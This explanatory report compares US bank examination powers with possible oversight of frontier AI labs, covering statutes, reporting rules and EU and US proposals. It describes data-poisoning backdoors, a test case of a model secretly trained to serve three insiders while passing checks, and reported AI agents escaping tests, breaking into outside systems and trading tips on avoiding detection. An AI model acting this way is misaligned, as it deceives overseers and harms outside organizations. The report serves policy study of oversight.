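# Bank examination powers as a model for access to frontier AI labs

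## What bank examiners may do and why the model is proposed for AI labs

In a bank examination, government officials use their legal right to inspect records that depositors and shareholders cannot see, such as loan files, internal accounts and board minutes. State governments in the United States began examining banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. In the 2020s researchers proposed similar oversight for frontier AI labs, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic cited bank supervision as a precedent when he offered outside evaluators an ongoing presence inside the company.

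An examiner is an official with statutory power to inspect a bank and question its staff. Three federal agencies employ examiners, and which agency is in charge depends largely on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks that it insures. State agencies also examine state-chartered banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*, so one bank may have several supervisors. The San Francisco Fed describes the work of examiners, who do not manage the banks, as understanding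 a bank's main risks and how well the bank handles them, and requiring it to correct poor handling.

### Supervision and the enforcement of rules

Unlike a prosecutor, a bank examiner can object to what a bank does without showing that it broke a rule. Suppose a bank meets every capital requirement but has doubled its lending to property developers in a year, and its chief risk officer reports to the head of lending. Even if neither fact breaks a rule, an examiner may object to both, ask for changes and come back some months later to see whether management made them. Supervision in this sense is continuing oversight by officials who have rights to non-public information and discretion to act on it. Daniel Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding,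 but that banks usually comply anyway.

The usual justification for bank examination is that, in the words of the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk". Tarullo gives a more exact reason. The public wants to limit a bank's risk of failure, but nobody can measure that risk directly, so regulators write rules about things they can measure, such as capital (roughly, how much of the bank's funding its owners have put up) and liquidity (how much it holds in cash or in assets it can sell quickly). Examiners are there to notice when a bank satisfies those rules while its real risk rises, which can happen because its balance sheet is opaque to outsiders and because some lines of business grow very fast.

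Examiners do not always notice problems, or do not act in time. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed in the spring of 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. Members of Congress, bank trade associations and the agencies themselves all put much of the blame on supervision. Tarullo points out that Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make a bank, which makes it hard to say what the examiners should have done. He also argues that such lapses are likely to recur even under agency heads who believe in strict supervision. Supervision of AI labs based on this model would have the same difficulty.

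### The powers and the yearly cycle

Congress has given the federal agencies, by statute, six powers that matter for the comparison:

- Every insured bank must file a call report, a standard statement of its condition, each quarter, and the largest banks send their supervisors a good deal more.
- In an on-site examination, examiners gather evidence from the bank itself instead of relying on the reports it has filed.
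- Examiners may question a bank's officers and agents under oath, which exposes a liar to criminal charges.
- The agencies may issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, and may ask a court to enforce them.
- They may examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks under contract, so a bank cannot put its records beyond reach by hiring someone else to keep them.
- They may order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, remove the officers responsible and impose fines.

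For about a century, federal bank examiners had wide rights to inspect banks but very few usable ways to act on what they found. By Tarullo's account, a nineteenth-century OCC examiner who found a national bank lending recklessly could demand a change, but the Comptroller could enforce the demand only by closing the bank, and only if the bank had also broken a requirement set by Congress. The Comptroller often held back because closing a bank over a modest breach would have cut off credit to the people who relied on it. Congress authorized orders to stop unsafe practices and the removal of officers in 1966, and fines in 1978.

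Examiners normally work on a supervisory cycle. The OCC's *Examinations* describes a full-scope, on-site review every 12 to 18 months, covering management's competence and the quality of the bank's assets, mainly its loans. Examiners do most of this in one visit at a small bank. At a large bank, according to the OCC's *Examination Planning and Control*, examination can continue for much of a 12-month cycle, and the agencies keep a dedicated team on each of the biggest banks.

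The team begins the year by choosing which risks to concentrate on. It then runs a series of narrower examinations, such as one on commercial lending and another on computer security. In each, the examiners request documents, interview staff, test a sample of transactions themselves and send their findings to management. Between examinations, they read the bank's reports and meet its managers. At the end of the cycle, they send the board a report with the combined results and ratings, and they add any problems the bank has not fixed to the next year's plan.

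The agencies have lately been doing less of this. Tarullo cites the Federal Reserve's plan, reported in October 2025, to cut its supervision staff by 30%. On September 10, 2026, the agencies made more community banks eligible for the longer, 18-month examination cycle, according to the Federal Reserve's *Vice Chair for Supervision Speeches and Testimonies* page. Anthropic's chief executive published his proposal two days later.

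### What there is to examine at an AI lab

An overseer, meaning a public body with examination powers over AI labs, would want much of what a bank examiner wants, such as internal emails, risk assessments, board papers and staff testimony. It would also want four things that no bank has.

The first is a model's weights. A modern AI model is a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in it, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model responds. A training program starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs come closer to what its developers want. Along the way, the developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Comparing two checkpoints is a little like comparing two month-end balance sheets. An examiner can tell when something changed, but not necessarily what the change means.

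Training data is the material used to make those adjustments. It consists first of a huge body of text, code and images, and later of a smaller set of examples, tasks and graded answers that shape how the model behaves. Usage logs record what people asked the model, what it produced and, where it can run programs or send messages, what actions it took.

These records matter more than they would at an ordinary software company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, explains that conventional software follows written instructions, so a security tool can flag an altered line, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data, so tampering with the data leaves no altered line to find. The report cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular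 trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Today's leading models are far larger, but within the tested range the number of documents needed hardly rose with model size, so the malicious share of the data shrank as the data grew.

### Wills's case for supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills's essay for the research organisation GovAI, makes the fullest argument for applying bank supervision to AI. Detailed rules suit industries that change slowly and that regulators understand. Frontier AI changes quickly and regulators do not understand it well, so a rule written for this year's models may be pointless or harmful by next year. Without oversight, the government stays ignorant until something goes wrong. Wills argues that supervision lets officials learn first and intervene in proportion to what they learn, starting with informal advice and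 using compulsion only if necessary.

His scheme would bar companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervised companies would file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might do little beyond spreading good practice from one lab to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They would also see unannounced models that a company uses internally, which matters because a lab may use its strongest system for its own research for months before the public hears of it.

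Wills concedes that the model has several risks. Discretion fits poorly with the rule of law, since officials may use it arbitrarily and a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them. This is an old complaint about banking, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* treats the choice between bright-line rules and official discretion as one of the two basic tensions in bank supervision. Supervisors may also go easy on an industry that can offer them much higher salaries. They may be overzealous and block useful work, or expand into matters that other regulators handle better. An agency that holds the labs' secrets also becomes a target for hackers. Wills thinks careful design can contain all of these risks.

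That confidence rests largely on analogy. Governments supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials do, and Wills takes this as a sign that supervision can work in other industries. These examples show that governments choose supervision in such cases, but they don't show that it works, and the bank failures of 2023 are evidence against it. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a demanding standard. Supervision is justified only if it meets three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of official discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. The last condition is the doubtful one for AI, because a supervisor might read everything in a lab and still be unable to tell whether its model is dangerous.

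Events have strengthened the case for at least the information rights. Wills argued for a light start because the gravest risks of AI were still speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, without instructions, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Beatrice Nolan's *Fortune* report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), adds that researchers later uncovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to trade tips on avoiding detection. An examiner with the right to read OpenAI's incident records could have learned of that episode before outsiders found it.

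### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing the development of AI. One is the OpenAI incident, and the other is that AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors, which speeds up progress further. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first step of his plan is for every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab by agreement with it. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models behave as intended. They would look at the training process as well as the finished model.

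Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and says it has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and by November had begun working with such evaluators on terms it had negotiated with them.

Embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners in where they sit and how much they may see, but they have no statutory power. A bank examiner is a public official whose right of entry comes from Congress, and the bank cannot withdraw it. Dave Karpf (2026) raises a related objection about motive in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asks why such an industry should be allowed to police itself.

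Part of the answer is that Amodei did not ask for that. The September essay calls on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. But these are proposals. The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary.

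### Two questions and a test case

The value of bank examination as a template for AI labs depends partly on whether access reveals the AI model or only the company. A loan is a contract, so an examiner who reads the file and checks the borrower's payments learns most of what there is to know about it. A lab's files record what its staff did, tested and believed, but the model's behavior next month in a situation nobody tested depends on its weights, which no one can read like a contract. The value of the template also depends on whether the person who sees a problem can do anything about it, a question that took about a century to settle for the OCC's examiners.

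An example makes it easier to judge both the powers of bank examiners and the case for using them as a model for AI labs. Suppose an executive and two engineers at a lab secretly train its next AI system to serve the three of them. The system helps ordinary users well and passes the company's tests, but it favours the three when it reviews a government agency's software or advises directors on who should run the company. It has a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition, put into it by training, to serve particular people against its stated purpose.

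Researchers, who usually call this a "secret loyalty", take the possibility seriously. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, lists an executive at an AI company among the people a model might covertly serve. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes two ways these loyalties vary. The first is how often the loyalty operates, from only when a single password triggers it to constantly watching for opportunities. The second is how freely the model acts, from giving one fixed response to doing whatever it judges would help most. The three insiders in the test case want a model near the high end of both scales.

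Nobody has publicly shown a model like that. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though they expected this might change soon. The nearest case in a public product is xAI's Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to be looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and without intent the case falls outside the definition. Narrow versions exist in the laboratory. In an experiment described in the research agenda, Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with only black-box access, who could send inputs and read outputs, could not tell the altered models from ordinary ones under realistic conditions. Asking a model outright never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly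 what sort of loyalty to look for.

The regular report probably wouldn't expose the three insiders if the staff who compile it know nothing of the scheme. The weights contain the loyalty, but an examiner who holds them has no direct way to find it among the numbers. Checkpoints from before and after the tampering would differ, but so do any two checkpoints. The training data might still include the examples the engineers used, but the engineers may have deleted them or chosen ones that look innocent. The logs would contain the biased answers among a vast number of honest ones. An examiner could also question the engineers under oath, along with the colleague who wondered at the time about an unexplained training run. If the examiner demanded records from the company that rents the lab its computers, they might include a record of that run that nobody inside the lab could edit.

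Finding the loyalty would also not be enough to stop it. A bank examiner's agency can order a bank to halt a practice and can remove the officers behind it. An embedded evaluator could report the discovery and, under the terms Anthropic announced in September as Nolan describes them, publish it without the company's editorial control. But the evaluator could not order the lab to withdraw the model. The company would make that decision, and in this case one of its executives is among the three.

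## Establishing the legal right to examine

A US bank examiner's right of entry comes from a few sections of the federal banking code, the oldest dating from 1864. No US official has an equivalent right over an AI lab. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a company's models, but the same law does not let it enter the company's building or put staff under oath.

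### The examination statutes

The main provision for national banks is section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. It requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, to appoint examiners, who must examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. An examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and may question its officers and agents under oath. The examiner doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing, and the right isn't limited to a list of documents.

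Examiners have the same power over a bank's affiliates (roughly, the other companies under the same control), but only as far as they need it to understand the affiliates' dealings with the bank. Without this power, a bank could move a loan it didn't want examined to a sister company. If an affiliate refuses, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day (the limit was $100 until 1989). A large bank would hardly notice the fine, but it could also lose its charter. In the test case, where three insiders secretly train a model to serve them, a rule like this would matter if they ran the training through a separate company that the executive controlled.

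Section 1820 of the U.S. Code's banking title, which applies to insured banks generally, provides for regular on-site examinations and lets the federal agency that supervises a bank take sworn testimony on any matter concerning the bank's affairs or ownership. If a witness will not cooperate, section 1818(n) allows the agency to subpoena people and documents from anywhere in the country and to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. An ordinary examination is enough to justify a subpoena, and Congress stated the same rule explicitly for foreign banks in a parallel provision.

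Most other officials have no such access. Section 484 of the U.S. Code's banking title limits "visitorial powers" over national banks to those authorized by federal law or held by the courts or Congress. This is an old term for a government's right to inspect a corporation's books and supervise its conduct. The section's only exception lets state examiners check a national bank's records for unclaimed property if they have reasonable cause.

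The Supreme Court decided how far this exclusion goes in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for non-public lending data to see whether they discriminated by race, and had made clear that he would subpoena them if they refused. The OCC and a banks' trade group sued to stop him. The Court held, five to four, that New York could sue a national bank for breaking the state's fair-lending law and obtain evidence through the lawsuit, but could not demand the bank's records on its own authority. The majority reasoned that section 484 bars states only from supervising national banks, which includes inspecting their books at will, and not from enforcing state law against them in court.

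Congress would face the same choice for AI. If it created a federal overseer and copied section 484, California and New York could still sue labs but could not examine them. If it left that section out, a lab might have to admit several sets of examiners, each of which would have to protect its own copy of the lab's secrets.

### What a bank gets in return

Banks accept examination because they need things that only the government can give them. A company cannot operate as a bank without a charter, and few people would keep their savings in a bank without deposit insurance. The FDIC can examine a bank that has only applied for insurance. A foreign bank that wants insurance for a US subsidiary must first sign a binding commitment to let the FDIC examine the subsidiary's affiliates. A bank that shuts out its examiners therefore risks losing its business, a much stronger threat than a fine.

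AI labs have made no such exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic are registered in Delaware, which does not review a company's models before registering it, and no government insures their users. Congress could try to create an exchange, for instance by offering developers protection from some lawsuits over their users' actions in return for accepting examination. But a lab could decline, and the lab with the most to hide would have the most reason to. Wills expects companies to cooperate with supervisors because openness earns them lighter treatment, but that gives a lab little incentive unless the supervisor could also treat it more harshly.

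### Statute, licence or contract

The simplest legal basis would be a general statute. Congress could require every company that trains models above a certain size to admit examiners, whether or not the company wants anything from the government. The statute would cover unwilling companies, but the penalty for refusal would probably be a fine, and the largest labs could afford a big one.

Wills proposes requiring a licence to train models above a computing threshold. This is closer to a bank charter, because a company that refused an examiner would have to stop training such models. It is also the most intrusive choice, because the government would decide who may build AI. The government would also have to revise the threshold regularly as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power.

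So far the US government has mostly relied on contracts. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), officials had renegotiated Biden-era arrangements. In June President Trump gave officials until August 1 to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they met the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. Contracts are quick to make because no legislature has to vote on them, but they cover only what the company has agreed to and last only as long as it agrees.

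Another proposal combines legal compulsion with contract, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does. FINRA is a private body that oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. Members agree to hand over records and testify when FINRA asks, and it can expel those who refuse. Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in April. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an industry-funded version with federal supervision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the supporters, describes the idea as an attempt to find a middle option between free markets and direct control.

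Such a body would raise a constitutional question about how much government power a private organization may use. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI version of FINRA would therefore need a public agency that could review its most serious penalty before it took effect, and that agency would need enough expertise to judge the case for itself.

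### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. An official who wants a company's private records must normally get a warrant or, more often, issue a demand that the company can challenge before a neutral decision-maker. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspectors will come.

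The leading case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn. Police officers asked the owner for his licence and his record of the vehicles he held. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen cars and parts. The Court upheld the search. It held that such inspections require a substantial government interest in regulating the trade, a need to inspect without warrants, and a law that both tells owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

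*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception look much narrower. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to object first. The majority said the Court had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Banking is not among them, but lower courts have treated it in much the same way. In *United States v. Chuang* (1990), for example, an appeals court held that the head of a New York bank could not reasonably expect privacy in bank documents that examiners found in his office.

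It is hard to say whether AI labs would qualify as a closely regulated industry. They have had little regulation so far, and the *Patel* majority looked for an industry that poses a clear and significant risk to the public. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court wrote that a new industry can qualify if it is dangerous enough, and gave nuclear power as its example. A government lawyer could now point to AI agents that have broken into other companies' systems. A lab's lawyer would answer that these companies mostly write software and run computers.

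A general statute could avoid the argument by copying the banking agencies' subpoenas, which a company can challenge in court before it complies. A challenge would cause delay, during which an insider could delete logs. The *Patel* majority addressed a similar risk in hotels by allowing an officer who suspects tampering to guard the guest register until a hearing. The digital equivalent would be an immediate order to preserve records, perhaps with a copy held by someone outside the lab.

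A licence alone would not settle the question, because Los Angeles hotels needed licences too. Licence conditions that state what examiners may inspect and when would help, since *Burger* requires those limits. A company that agrees to a search by contract has little basis to object, unless the government forced it to agree.

### Trade secrets

The value of a model's weights depends heavily on secrecy, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing data would be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised secrecy. It found no taking for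 data that Monsanto submitted later, knowing the agency might disclose it.

Examination therefore seems safe from takings claims as long as the overseer keeps what it learns confidential. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about union organizers' access to farms, supports this, because the Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not takings. The government risks a takings claim if it publishes a lab's secrets or lets a competitor benefit from them.

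A licence might give the government the most room, since a lab that accepts its terms is in Monsanto's later position, but only if a court considers permission to train a frontier model a special benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that permission to sell a hazardous chemical is such a benefit, but refused to apply that reasoning to farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop in order to sell the rest. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." If the lab won, the usual remedy would be compensation, so examination could continue, but the government might owe billions of dollars for exposed weights.

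### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest examination powers over AI now in force in the West. Article 91 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*) lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, may evaluate the model itself (European Commission, *Article 92*). The office may also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks across the EU, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. It must consult a board of member states' representatives before evaluating a model.

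Article 92 mentions access through "APIs", the connections by which software uses a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further, allowing the Commission to require access to the weights and to the computers that host the model, and to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. The Commission's access may match any that the company gives its own employees. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

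Under the same regulation, the Commission can make a company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so the company can't learn the tests and prepare its next model for them. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This may count against evaluators who work inside a lab by agreement.

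The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to companies that refuse access or supply misleading information, as well as to those that break the Act's other rules. That is far more than the $5,000 a day in the banking code, but the Commission's right to examine is narrower. It must state the purpose of each request for access, while a bank examiner can return every year and read everything without giving a reason. None of these articles provides for sworn testimony.

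The AI Office soon used its powers for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about agents that escaped from tests in the summer. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's got into three other organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

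The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission, because the agents attacked real organizations, but lawmakers wrote this exception with planned trials in mind, not accidents.

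If the lawyers are right, the Commission's rights are weakest when a lab first finds out what a model can do. Bank examiners can look at a product before the bank sells it, because it is among "all the affairs of the bank". In the test case, the Commission could probably demand the finished system's weights once it was on sale, but the lab might resist a demand for records of the earlier secret training.

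### Powers in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but it gives no official a new right to enter a lab and check whether a report is true. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It places a new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already examines state-chartered banks and insurers, but the office's AI powers are mainly to collect reports, make rules and publish its own assessments.

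The American proposal closest to a full examination right is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and ban companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data, and a company that broke the law would owe at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

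The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has broad powers to demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are legally binding, but they are part of an investigation of possible consumer protection violations and end when it does. The secret training in the test case might well count as deception, since the lab would be selling a biased system as an honest one, but the FTC would first need some reason to suspect it.

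The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 gives officials no right to examine anything. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and let the companies police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

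| Legal basis | What officials can demand | From whom | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination statutes | Any records, entry, sworn testimony | Banks, their affiliates and contractors | Fines, loss of charter, prison for defying a subpoena | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Documents, information and access to models, including weights | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission is assessing replies to its first requests |
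| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
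| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, weights, training data and other materials | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| FTC investigations | Documents, written answers, testimony | Most companies, though not banks | Court order, then contempt of court | In use against Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Six signatories | None | Voluntary |

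Amodei's November essay outlines what a federal law might add. Under his five principles, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from building ever better successors with little human help, and would control the pace of the frontier as a whole. Developers in California already have to do some of the risk assessment. The embedded evaluators would come closest to bank examiners if the law prevented the company from withdrawing their access. The speed limits would depend on these evaluators or people like them, because outsiders cannot see how much of a lab's research its own models are doing.

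### Companies that rent computers to the labs

A right to examine only a lab's own premises would miss much of the evidence, because many labs train and run models on computers that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Banks have long paid other firms to process their records, and Congress addressed this in a 1962 law on bank service companies. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1867, when a bank hires a contractor for certain services, the bank's supervisor can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell the supervisor about the arrangement within 30 days. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia that year.

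The EU's regulation covers the computers that host a model, but the order goes to the developer, who then has to get the cloud company to cooperate. A rule like section 1867 would let the overseer approach the cloud company directly. That matters most when the suspect works at the lab, because the overseer could compare the lab's list of training runs with the cloud company's bills before anyone at the lab knew about the inquiry. In the test case, a week of heavy computing that appears on the bill but not on the list would be a good reason to question the two engineers.

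A cloud company's records would usually show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what it trained on them. Google and xAI also run large data centers of their own, so for some of their work there would be no outside bill to compare with the lab's records. Altering an existing model can take far less computing power than building one, so engineers might rent enough for a few days from a provider the lab had never used, leaving no record with the lab or its usual cloud company.

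## Requiring regular reports

Examiners read a bank's latest quarterly call report before they arrive. AI labs file nothing comparable. California collects incident reports, but no US official regularly receives figures that would show what a lab's computers were doing. The Commerce Department proposed to collect such figures in 2024, but the plan failed within five months.

### What banks file

The 1864 law that created the right to examine banks also required them to report. The current version of that requirement, *Reports to Comptroller of the Currency* (12 U.S.C. § 161), makes every national bank file reports of condition and lets the Comptroller demand a special report from any one bank. The Comptroller may also ask for a bank's position on any past day, so the bank cannot adjust its books beforehand. 12 U.S.C. § 1817(a) extends the duty to all insured banks, which must file four reports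 a year on common dates.

The federal agencies set the forms through a joint body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Under the FFIEC (2023) instructions, a bank with foreign offices or at least $100 billion in assets files the longest of three forms. Other banks file a shorter one, and most of those with less than $5 billion in assets may choose the shortest. Each form contains a balance sheet and an income statement. Supporting schedules break down the bank's loans by type and give details of its deposits, capital and overdue loans. Another schedule covers promises that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as unused credit card limits.

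The report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, or 35 days for a bank with several foreign offices, and the agencies grant no extensions. The chief financial officer signs a declaration that the report is correct. Three directors other than that officer must also sign (two at state banks outside the Federal Reserve System), stating that they have examined the report and believe it to be true. The bank keeps the signed copy and its working papers for three years. Most of the figures are public, and until 1994 a national bank also had to print its balance sheet in a local newspaper.

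Penalties for late or false reports rise with the bank's degree of fault. Under section 164 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, a national bank that makes an honest mistake despite sensible precautions, or accidentally files slightly late, owes up to $2,000 a day. The bank has to prove that the error was innocent. Other late or misleading reports cost up to $20,000 a day. If the bank knew that a report was false, or did not care whether it was true, the daily limit is $1 million or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. The agencies have since raised these amounts for inflation.

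### Why the figures are hard to fake

Software checks each call report against tests that the FFIEC publishes in advance, before the agencies accept it. A report must pass some of these tests, and if it fails any of the others, the bank must explain why. The tests catch mistakes more than fraud. Fraud is hard to commit mainly because of how banks keep their accounts.

Every transaction goes into a bank's books twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so a false figure in one place requires another elsewhere. Suppose a borrower has stopped paying interest on a $10 million loan and the bank wants to hide it. If the bank keeps recording the interest as income, no cash comes in to match it, so the bank must also record a growing amount of interest owed. If the bank lends the borrower the money to pay the interest, the loan itself grows. An examiner who compares several quarterly reports can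 see either pattern.

The definitions are also fixed. Congress defined "deposit" by statute, and banks must follow standard accounting rules for most other terms. If a bank and its supervisor read an instruction differently, the supervisor can impose its own reading and make the bank file again. As a result, a figure means roughly the same thing whichever bank reports it.

A bank's customers and other banks also hold records that match its own. When one bank keeps money at another, the first records the deposit as an asset and the second records it as a debt. Both report for the same day, so the entries should agree. Borrowers have their loan contracts, and depositors have their statements.

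None of this establishes what a loan is worth, because the books balance even when the borrower is about to go bankrupt. To value it, someone has to read the file and judge whether the borrower will repay the loan.

### How quickly an examination goes out of date

That judgment can lose its value within months. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared the ratings that examiners gave US banks with a statistical model that used only public accounting data. Examiners rated each bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (CAMEL) from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and gave the bank an overall score on the same scale. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in full.

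Cole and Gunther took seven figures from the call reports for the end of 1985, including capital, net income and overdue loans, and estimated how each related to a bank's chance of failing between April 1986 and March 1988. They then put the figures for the end of 1987 into the same formula to predict failures over the two years from April 1988. They had examiners' ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in that period. They made two rankings of the banks, one by rating and one by predicted chance of failure, and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst 10% of each.

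| Ratings included, by date of the accounts examined | Banks | Failures caught by examiners' ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All available ratings | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
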